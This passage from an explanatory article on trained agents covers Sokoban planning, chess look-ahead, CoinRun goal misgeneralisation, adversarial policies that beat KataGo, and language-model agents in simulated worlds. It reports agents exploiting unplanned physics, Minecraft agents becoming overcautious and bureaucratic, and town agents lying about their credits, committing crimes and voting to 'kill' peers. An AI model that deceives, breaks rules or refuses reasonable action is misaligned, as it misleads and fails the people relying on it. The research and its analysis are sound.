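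In the handcrafted levels, by contrast, the agent's route was easier to change than the box's. The two results are probably compatible, because later work on the same type of network found that its plan for the agent's movement affects the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In the handcrafted levels that test the agent's route, the agent walks a long way before it pushes anything.

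### Pacing to gain time

The agent in the corridor paced because a badly designed bonus rewarded pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their Sokoban agent sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these loops began in the first five steps of a level.

The researchers suspected that the loops gave the network time to finish its plan before it made a push it couldn't undo. The plans were worse than usual when a loop began, and they improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, these agents did it more often, but the total number of steps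 spent looping or standing still stayed about the same.

Some loops may still be accidents, but removing them all without giving the agent time to stand still would make it worse at the puzzle. Someone who watched only the screen would probably have called all of them wasted movement.

### How the parts produce a route

Probes find information but don't explain how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers per square, which gives 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59 held parts of the plan. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

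Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 11%. The first group is larger, but erasing just 37 channels chosen at random from it still reduced the share by 41%.

The weights between these channels build a route in roughly the following way:

1. Some weights put high numbers beside the boxes and targets, where a route could start or end.
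2. Others copy a high number to the next square. In the "push right" channel they copy it to the right, because that is where the box will be after the push. Other weights work backward from the target. Weaker weights link one direction to another, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. The same copying weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets another route grow.
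4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

The researchers tested the third step by making the negative numbers near a wall positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. In a larger test on moments from 512 levels, the same change stopped the erasure in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves. It did so in only 49% of cases in the channels for the next few moves, where negative numbers also have other uses, such as suppressing competing directions.

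The researchers also used this understanding to improve the network. The original couldn't solve long zig-zag levels bigger than 15 by 15, because the numbers faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25, without further training.

The circuit-level work confirms Bush and colleagues' main findings that the network forms a plan, that the plan guides the agent, and that routes grow from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues also criticise the earlier probes for finding a representation that is "predictive, not causal", because the probes gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. This criticism is too strong for boxes, where interventions through the probe worked 83% of the time and interventions through the channels 86%. It is fairer for the agent's own movement, where the figures were 21% and 53%.

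It is harder to settle whether the network evaluates its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports an unsuccessful search for a number that represented how good each plan was. It concludes, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the most valuable. The later work found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them. The mechanism selects the route with the larger numbers on the square where the routes compete, but these numbers don't reflect how much reward that route would bring.

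The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because it finishes building that one first. In one experiment, researchers set up a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, and filled in all but two squares of each route in the network's memory. The network chose the longer one. Although the reward penalised every step, the network had learned a process that tends to produce short routes, not a way of comparing their lengths.

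Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless consider the network an example of a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Their case is reasonable under the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use, since the network extends possible routes, computes where the box would go, and drops the routes that fail. Someone who thinks planning requires comparing the value of complete plans could accept these findings and still disagree.

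The account also can't explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, and 21 channels remain unlabelled. Sometimes moving the agent one square changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Concepts and look-ahead in chess

Chess networks are much larger, and nobody has described one in comparable detail. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for a broad range of human chess concepts and traced when and where in the network each one appeared during training. Because AlphaZero trained only against itself, it can't have copied these concepts from people. The rules of chess and the need to win seem to have been enough to make some of the same distinctions useful.

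This approach can find only concepts that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts in AlphaZero that are missing from human games. The researchers kept only the concepts they could teach to another AI system, then asked four leading grandmasters to study positions that illustrated those concepts.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a chess network considers future moves, since a network can recognise good positions without doing so. They studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search program. With the search switched off, the network processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability.

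In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network, Leela, looks ahead, it needs information about h4 to choose the knight move. To test this, the researchers ran Leela on the puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, then replaced its activity for a single square in the first run with the activity for that square from the second. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so that the test would pick up more than simple rules of thumb.

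In one of the middle layers, replacing the activity for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, even the most influential one in each puzzle had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%. One component often passes information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing that single connection was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

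These results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, discarding those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before this filtering. The evidence of looking ahead was weaker in the other 17%.

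More recent work supports this qualified conclusion. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead. If that is right, finding a mechanism in a network doesn't guarantee that the network will act on its result.

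### Why training produced this mechanism

Knowing how a network chooses its moves does not explain why training produced that method rather than another. One clue is when the method appears during training. Bush and colleagues saved their Sokoban network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The plans became readable mostly during this period, and the agent also began to benefit from standing still. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, the mechanism by which competing directions suppress each other was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

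Planning appeared early in training, which suggests that this network could learn to plan easily. The interventions are much better evidence that readable plans caused the improvement than the match in timing, which is weak evidence because many things improve early in training. The probe scores would also rise as the agent's behaviour became less erratic, since erratic behaviour is hard to predict from anything.

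Four more networks trained from different seeds had similar channels and copying weights, so chance doesn't seem to explain much either. The simulated humanoids, by contrast, developed very different gaits from one seed to the next.

The network's structure probably matters a great deal. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it applies the same weights to every square, so it has to learn a rule such as "a box pushed right will be one square further right" only once. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a network without this layout might solve the same puzzles in another way. Planning does not seem to require repeated passes before each move, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in a network with nine layers and only one pass per move. They found it too in a network with one layer and nine passes, which solved 85% of new levels.

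In chess, the designers may have contributed more directly to the network's look-ahead. Systems like AlphaZero and Leela train the network to predict the moves their search program chooses after looking ahead. Training still produced the look-ahead inside the network, since nobody specified how the network should make those predictions. But unlike the Sokoban agent, the network learned from the results of a search that people had written.

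For Sokoban, the most obvious remaining explanation for why the agent plans is the rule that boxes can't be pulled. One could test this by training the agent again with the same network and reward, but letting it pull boxes as well as push them. If planning is worthwhile because mistakes can be irreversible, the new agent should pace less and gain less from standing still. If it developed the same channels and used them just as much, the explanation would have to be something else, perhaps the penalty for each step or the layout of the network.

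## Tests outside the training conditions

Researchers can also test a trained agent by changing the game instead of the network. Moving the chest in the corridor was such a test. "Seeks the chest" and "always steps right" had fitted the agent's behaviour equally well, but they predicted opposite moves once the chest was in its new place.

The agent doesn't learn during such a test, so the test shows what training produced, but not which part of training produced it. It is useful only where the explanations predict different results. If a prediction fails, the explanation behind it is wrong, unless the change also damaged something else, as resetting the last layer may have done to the hide-and-seek agents. A successful prediction doesn't rule out other explanations that predict the same result.

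### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a simple platform game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so training can use as many as required.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, and it learned to reach the end reliably. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

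The agent still picked up many coins, because they were often in its way. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. The baseline for getting the coin in passing was 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who looked only at the 59% might have concluded that the agent usually went for the coin.

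The skill survived because the obstacles had varied during training. No fixed sequence of jumps would have worked in 100,000 different levels, so the agent had to learn to deal with obstacles it hadn't met before. But the coin's position had never varied, so running to the right and running to the coin brought exactly the same reward in every training level. The reward therefore couldn't determine which of the two the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever is easier. That is plausible here, since "right" is the same in every level and doesn't require recognising anything, but they did not measure it.

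Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and more variation helped further. This changes the reward surprisingly little. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 55% of the time in those levels, it loses less than 1% of the total reward. That difference can still be enough to decide between two policies that do equally well in all the other levels.

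*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese as a mouse in a maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues first trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they placed the cheese in a larger region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

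### What the agent was doing instead

Moving the coin ruled it out as the agent's goal, but at least two explanations remained. The agent could have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they trained together on the same reward and shared some layers. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

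In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They describe this as misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. The same behaviour would have been a success if the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things. The training reward was consistent with both goals, so the preference for colour presumably came from the network or the learning algorithm.

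It is less certain that these agents have goals at all. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two ways of explaining a path $\tau$ that the agent took. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the average probability of that path over many rewards the agent might be pursuing. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its average probability over many mechanical rules that have no goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and

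$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a test on made-up paths in a 20-by-20 grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location received a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route received about 0.07.

Whether an agent counts as seeking a goal depends on which mechanical rules are allowed as alternative explanations. In the grid, rules could respond only to the type of square directly ahead, so none could explain a direct route to a distant corner. In CoinRun, "keep right and jump over things" is also a mechanical rule, and it explains the behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is hard to apply outside small worlds. The evidence that the CoinRun agent was not seeking the coin is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was seeking anything else.

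### The strongest Go program and a very weak opponent

Researchers chose the change themselves in CoinRun, but in Go they trained a second agent to look for one. Go players take turns placing stones on a board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. "Visits" measure how much it searches before each move. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but otherwise it only placed stones or passed, like any other player.

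The first adversary beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

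| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour to choose a single move on good consumer hardware.

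The adversary is a poor player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, describes how Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it convincingly. Its win rate against KataGo therefore reflects a weakness in KataGo, not general skill at the game. The players can't be sensibly ranked by their results against one another, because the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice.

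People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that novices can beat would not be expected to win any of these games.

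Self-play probably explains why the weakness survived so much training. KataGo trained against copies of itself, which misjudged the same rings, so neither side was likely to attack them. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with such rings. By the following May, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a KataGo network searching only 32 visits. KataGo might have learned to judge rings in general or only rings like these, and the result was consistent with either. Wang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by training their adversary further against the repaired program.

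In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued these tests and tried two more defences. In one, the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Won by the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ring positions in training, to May 2023 | original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
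| the same, to December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same, to December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| the same, to May 2024 | attack with bigger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds | attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| different type of network | original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

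The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back.

The defences had some effect. The newly trained attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo searched 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. But the newly trained attacker still needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

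The peer-reviewed version, Tseng (2025), also concludes that none of the three defences withstood attackers trained specifically against them. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show how vulnerable a 2026 network would be.

### A missing concept or an ordinary blind spot

Wu's explanation for the mistake is that the network counts some liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works along a chain, but in a ring the total can return to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again. It might count ten or fifteen liberties for a ring that has five, and so classify the group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it.

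His best evidence is that the misjudgement goes away when he edits a position to break the ring but leave the group inside it surrounded. He was over 70% confident in the general idea, but agreed that it was "not proven" when RobertJasiek, a fellow player, challenged him in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

Tseng and colleagues tested the part of Wu's account about convolution. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but also misjudged rings. Convolution is therefore not needed for the weakness, though the transformer might have misjudged rings for a different reason. The rest of Wu's account could still be right. Adding up liberties stone by stone is simpler than keeping track of which ones have already been counted, and the two methods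 give different answers so rarely that training would hardly ever penalize the simpler one.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, argues in *David beats Go-liath* that Pelrine's wins show that deep learning does not entail "conceptual depth". On this reading, KataGo never acquired the general concept of a group of stones that human beginners learn in an afternoon.

The other reading is that every skilled player has blind spots. Wang and colleagues write that KataGo "must have weak spots", because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. RobertJasiek says that people's understanding also has gaps, possibly in other places. Nobody has put a human champion through a comparable test, in which the champion could never learn from a defeat and an opponent could practise against them for months while reading their intentions.

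The pattern of failures is more useful than the adversary's win rate, which can't distinguish the two readings because both predict that some losing line exists. Several programs share the weakness, it disappears when the ring is broken, and it comes back with differently shaped rings after nine rounds of practice. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between these shapes are subtle to a person and hardly change how hard it is to defend. If the problem were an isolated gap, that much practice should have closed it.

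This supports a narrow version of the first reading, that the programs' method of judging groups does not extend to rings. The claim that they have "no concept of a group" goes too far, since the same method works well enough in nearly every other position to beat professionals. The gift attack fits the second reading better, because it does not involve judging rings. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", which is accurate under either reading.

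### Naming pictures of nothing

Sometimes an agent passes a test that it ought to fail. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied two agents playing a game that Lazaridou and colleagues had designed a year earlier. A sender sees two photographs of different kinds of thing, say a beaver and a bayonet, and is told which is the target. It sends one of 100 symbols to a receiver, which sees the photographs in random order and guesses which is the target. If the receiver is right, both agents get a reward of 1.

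The agents become very good at this, but their success doesn't show that they have invented a word for "beaver". To encourage real naming, Lazaridou and colleagues had also made a harder version in which the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet from the sender. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on both versions and then replaced the pictures with random noise. If the symbols were names for objects, the receiver should have scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

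| Trained on | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

These results come from the best training run of each kind. Only 19 of 100 runs learned the harder version well, compared with 96 of 100 for the easier one.

In a further test, the researchers kept the same pair of noise inputs but switched which one was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time, so the sender was comparing the two inputs in some way. A simple code of this kind would use one symbol for "the target is the brighter one" and another for "the target is the darker one". It would work perfectly on any two pictures that both agents can see, even if the pictures are only noise.

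The agents also came to agree with each other while reflecting the pictures' content less closely. Two photographs of avocados started out very similar but came to look dissimilar to the sender, while a cabin in a field came to look almost the same as a telephone.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted any information about concepts. The middle column of the table suggests that this is slightly too strong. When the two agents see different beavers, a symbol can help only if it reflects something that beavers tend to share, and the agents scored well above 50%. But they may not have learned this from the game. Instead of photographs, they received lists of numbers from a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects. Even a crude comparison of those numbers would often give the same result for two different beavers. *Mutual influence between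 language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) makes the related complaint that such studies fix the agents' vision in advance, so the results concern how the agents' language relates to that visual input and not how they see.

Making the game harder doesn't necessarily produce names. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), the receiver has to find the target among 128 pictures, so saying which of two is brighter is no longer enough. But the agents could still succeed with something like a hash code, a short label calculated from a picture's fine detail, perhaps even from its individual pixels. Two agents with such a code could pick out the right photograph of a beaver every time without having a symbol that applied to other beavers.

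## Language-model agents in simulated worlds

The agents in the naming game processed images with a network that other researchers had already trained on photographs. Agents built on language models start with much more prior learning, because a language model is first trained to predict text, including physics lessons, game guides and descriptions of bowling. If such an agent sets up ten pins on its first day in a simulated world, it already knew about bowling from this earlier training.

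In the experiments described here, the agent is not trained while it is in the world, so the network's weights stay the same and nothing acts as a reward in the sense of the policy-gradient rule. The agent can keep what it learns only as text, either in its current conversation or in notes that it saves and reads later.

Much of its skill therefore comes from elsewhere. Some comes from pretraining on text, and some from later reward training, in which developers reward the model for outputs such as answers that people prefer or programs that pass their tests. The prompt, the written instructions the agent starts with, can give it a task or a personality. The harness determines what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what it remembers and what happens when it stops. Anyone who runs the agent can change the prompt and the harness. Pretraining and reward training both shape the weights,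 and usually only the developer can vary one without the other.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) describe what a language-model agent did on a simulated island when nobody gave it a task. The agent, Eko, was a coding assistant (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7) connected to a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received all this only as text.

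Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of the island. A program opened every session with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, the program told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program put the objects back in their places and cleared the conversation. Only the agent's own files remained, including a diary of events and a file of things it had learned.

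The agents stacked cubes into towers, climbed the platforms, threw cubes through the ring and bowled with the rock. One spelled its name in cubes. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four classical marks of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals the agent holds lightly.

A model that has read about bowling can imitate it anywhere, so the researchers also tested whether the agents had learned anything about this island. They gave each agent an hour at each of four tasks, and did the same with 13 new agents whose memory files were still blank:

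| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
| --- | --- | --- |
| build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| throw a block onto the Spire without climbing anything | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| build the tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

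The weights were identical in both groups, so the notes must have made the difference. To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then ran the agent five more times on each task. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. Without that knowledge, it built two five-block towers, the most that twelve cubes allow, instead of six. Its other scores stayed the same.

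Notes could also harm performance. Agent 7 had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted this false belief. Agent 12 recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, marked the claim as verified, and never got onto a platform in 30 hours.

These deletions are convincing evidence that the agents learned through their notes. They are weaker evidence that play made the agents more capable, because the new agents lacked 30 hours of experience of any kind. A better comparison would include agents instructed to survey the island systematically for 30 hours. If those agents did just as well, the improvement would be due to experience, whether or not it was playful.

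### The throw that nobody planned

Six agents discovered that they could throw a block much higher by releasing it mid-jump. The survey of the agents' memory files lists seven agents that recorded the technique. In agent 9's notes, a gentle throw from the ground reached a height of about 9 units, and the same throw during a jump reached nearly 26, well above the Spire's 20. When the researchers deleted the technique from another agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one.

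Cloos and colleagues had not known that their simulator allowed this. They had described the world to another coding assistant, Codex, which wrote the code and added a rule that thrown objects keep part of the thrower's velocity. As with box surfing in hide-and-seek, the agents exploited a rule their world's designers did not know about, but this time a language model had written it.

Pretraining also contributed. Before its first mid-jump throw, agent 9 asked whether the block would inherit its upward velocity, a question familiar from physics lessons. It then tested the opposite case by throwing a block while falling, and the block peaked lower than one thrown from the ground. The agent already knew the rule from pretraining and learned on the island that it also held there. Such background knowledge could also mislead an agent. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects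 because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

### "Naturally curious"

One of Eko's files described it as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. An agent that reads this may explore only because it was told to. To check, Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without the description and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of their activities.

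They also kept the description and changed the model. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things than Opus 4.7, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. So the description was not enough to make these models behave like Opus 4.7, which did not need it. These models also ran in different coding assistants, so the harness changed too. But smaller Claude models, which ran in the same assistant as Opus 4.7, also scored lower on the marks of play. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, scored about a fifth as much.

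Agents given the shorter prompt still had a good deal of guidance. The file for learned knowledge came with a template that suggested labelling claims as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses, and noting what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Cloos and colleagues compare Eko to a scientist because it proposed explanations and tested them, but the template suggested something very similar, and the agents without the description had it too.

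The harness also helped keep the agents busy. The researchers had found that agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, and that clearing the conversation every hour reduced this. Clearing it probably also contributed to the "repetition with variation". Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, and it started each session with the cubes back in their original places and a list of the figures it had already made.

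Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, she told MIT Technology Review that the models might really be playing, but that the paper does not establish it. Nathan Cloos went further in an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, saying that Eko's play shares some basic causal mechanisms with human and animal play. The study's evidence for this is that Eko's activities improved its later performance. Human and animal play has this effect too, but different mechanisms could produce it. The paper is more careful and states that it does not identify the mechanisms inside the agents.

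### A leader from the top of a list

In another experiment from 2026, 50 agents in Minecraft received a one-sentence task to build a thriving civilisation. All ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and could message one another and share files. Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs ran the colony for three hours and published the results as *Agents in Games*, according to PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft*.

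The agents had a directory of names with Ada at the top. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada. Ada received 616 direct messages in all, drew up a plan for the settlement and began to decide on building, storage and tasks, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*. Other agents asked Ada for permission before they acted, although they had held no election.

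If every agent had picked a name at random, only about one would have picked Ada. The 46 choices were not independent, because the agents were copies of one model reading the same list and so made nearly the same decision. After that, it was reasonable to write to Ada, because she had heard from almost everyone and knew more than any other agent about what was going on. The order of names in the directory may have been enough to start this hierarchy.

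This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers ran the colony only once. A model trained on human text could also favour the name Ada because of Ada Lovelace, whom many people call the first programmer. Researchers could easily test whether position mattered by moving Ada to the bottom of the directory, or by showing each agent the names in a different order. If it did, a different agent should lead in the first case, and the first messages should go to different agents in the second.

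The source of the colony's caution is harder to trace. Monsters killed 22 agents in the first 20 minutes. Agents that died lost only their equipment and returned at once, but Ada eventually ordered the other agents to stay in lit shelters and wait for safe tasks. Food ran short and the administration grew. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes four agents spending eleven minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

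An agent trained by reward in Minecraft would probably have learned that dying there matters little. The researchers saw a resemblance between these agents' caution and that of agents that write software, which also become overcautious when something looks risky. A behaviour that suits another setting better than the one where it appears may have been learned in that other setting, so this caution may have come from reward training on software tasks. It may also have come from the prompt, which asked for a thriving civilisation, since frequent deaths could count against that goal.

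In a later match between ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents and ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents, a faulty tool in the harness stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that blocks could not be broken. Someone who watched only the match might have thought the Claude agents understood the game poorly, when they had drawn a wrong conclusion from the faulty tool.

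### Five towns under the same rules

Eko and the colony both suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models by giving them identical towns. Each town had ten agents with assigned roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and ran for 15 days. The agents needed energy to survive, and they could talk, trade, write and vote. The rules prohibited punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings, but the agents had tools for all three.

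The researchers ran one town on each of four models and a fifth on a mixture:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Lies confirmed from records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | many, until the town died out | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | 0 | 0 |
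| all four | 3 | 237 | 15 | 12 |

The figure of 683 comes from Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Akkil and colleagues kept the rules, roles and starting conditions the same, so the model is the best explanation for differences this large. They say they ran each version several times and the general outcome was consistent, but they report numbers from only one run of each.

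Single columns of the table are easy to misread. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, but they also cast no votes and died out. The Claude town had no crimes and the most confirmed lies, nearly all from agents that claimed to have run out of credits and begged for more while the records showed that they had some left. However, the Grok town lasted less than four days. Its four lies work out at about one a day, much the same rate as in the Claude town, which lasted 15. (The count for Claude leaves out 11 further deceptions that were part of experiments the agents had declared.)

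Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. They attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority in the mixed town, yet elsewhere they praise the two Claude agents there for working steadily among a majority that broke the rules. The records fit a law-abiding majority better, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third Gemini agent committed three, so agents with the same model in the same town could behave very differently. With only two or three agents per model, a model's average is a poor guide to how another agent with that model would behave.

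The researchers all work for Emergence AI, which built the platform. They use the results to argue that short tests of single agents are not enough and that platforms like theirs should supplement them. The company therefore has an interest in dramatic outcomes. But the researchers released their prompts and logs, used each vendor's cheaper models and explicitly declined to rank them. Belinda Chiera, an outside researcher, told Live Science that open-ended worlds make causes harder to isolate. Another, Adrian Kosowski, warned against reading too much into single runs.

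In September 2026, Emergence released a second study, in which its researchers exposed agents to phishing and false information. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that some agents then voted to "kill" another agent. The staged events are an obvious further source of that behaviour, but only a matching town without them could show how much they contributed.

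### One model in two harnesses

The opposite experiment keeps the model and changes the harness. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context management.

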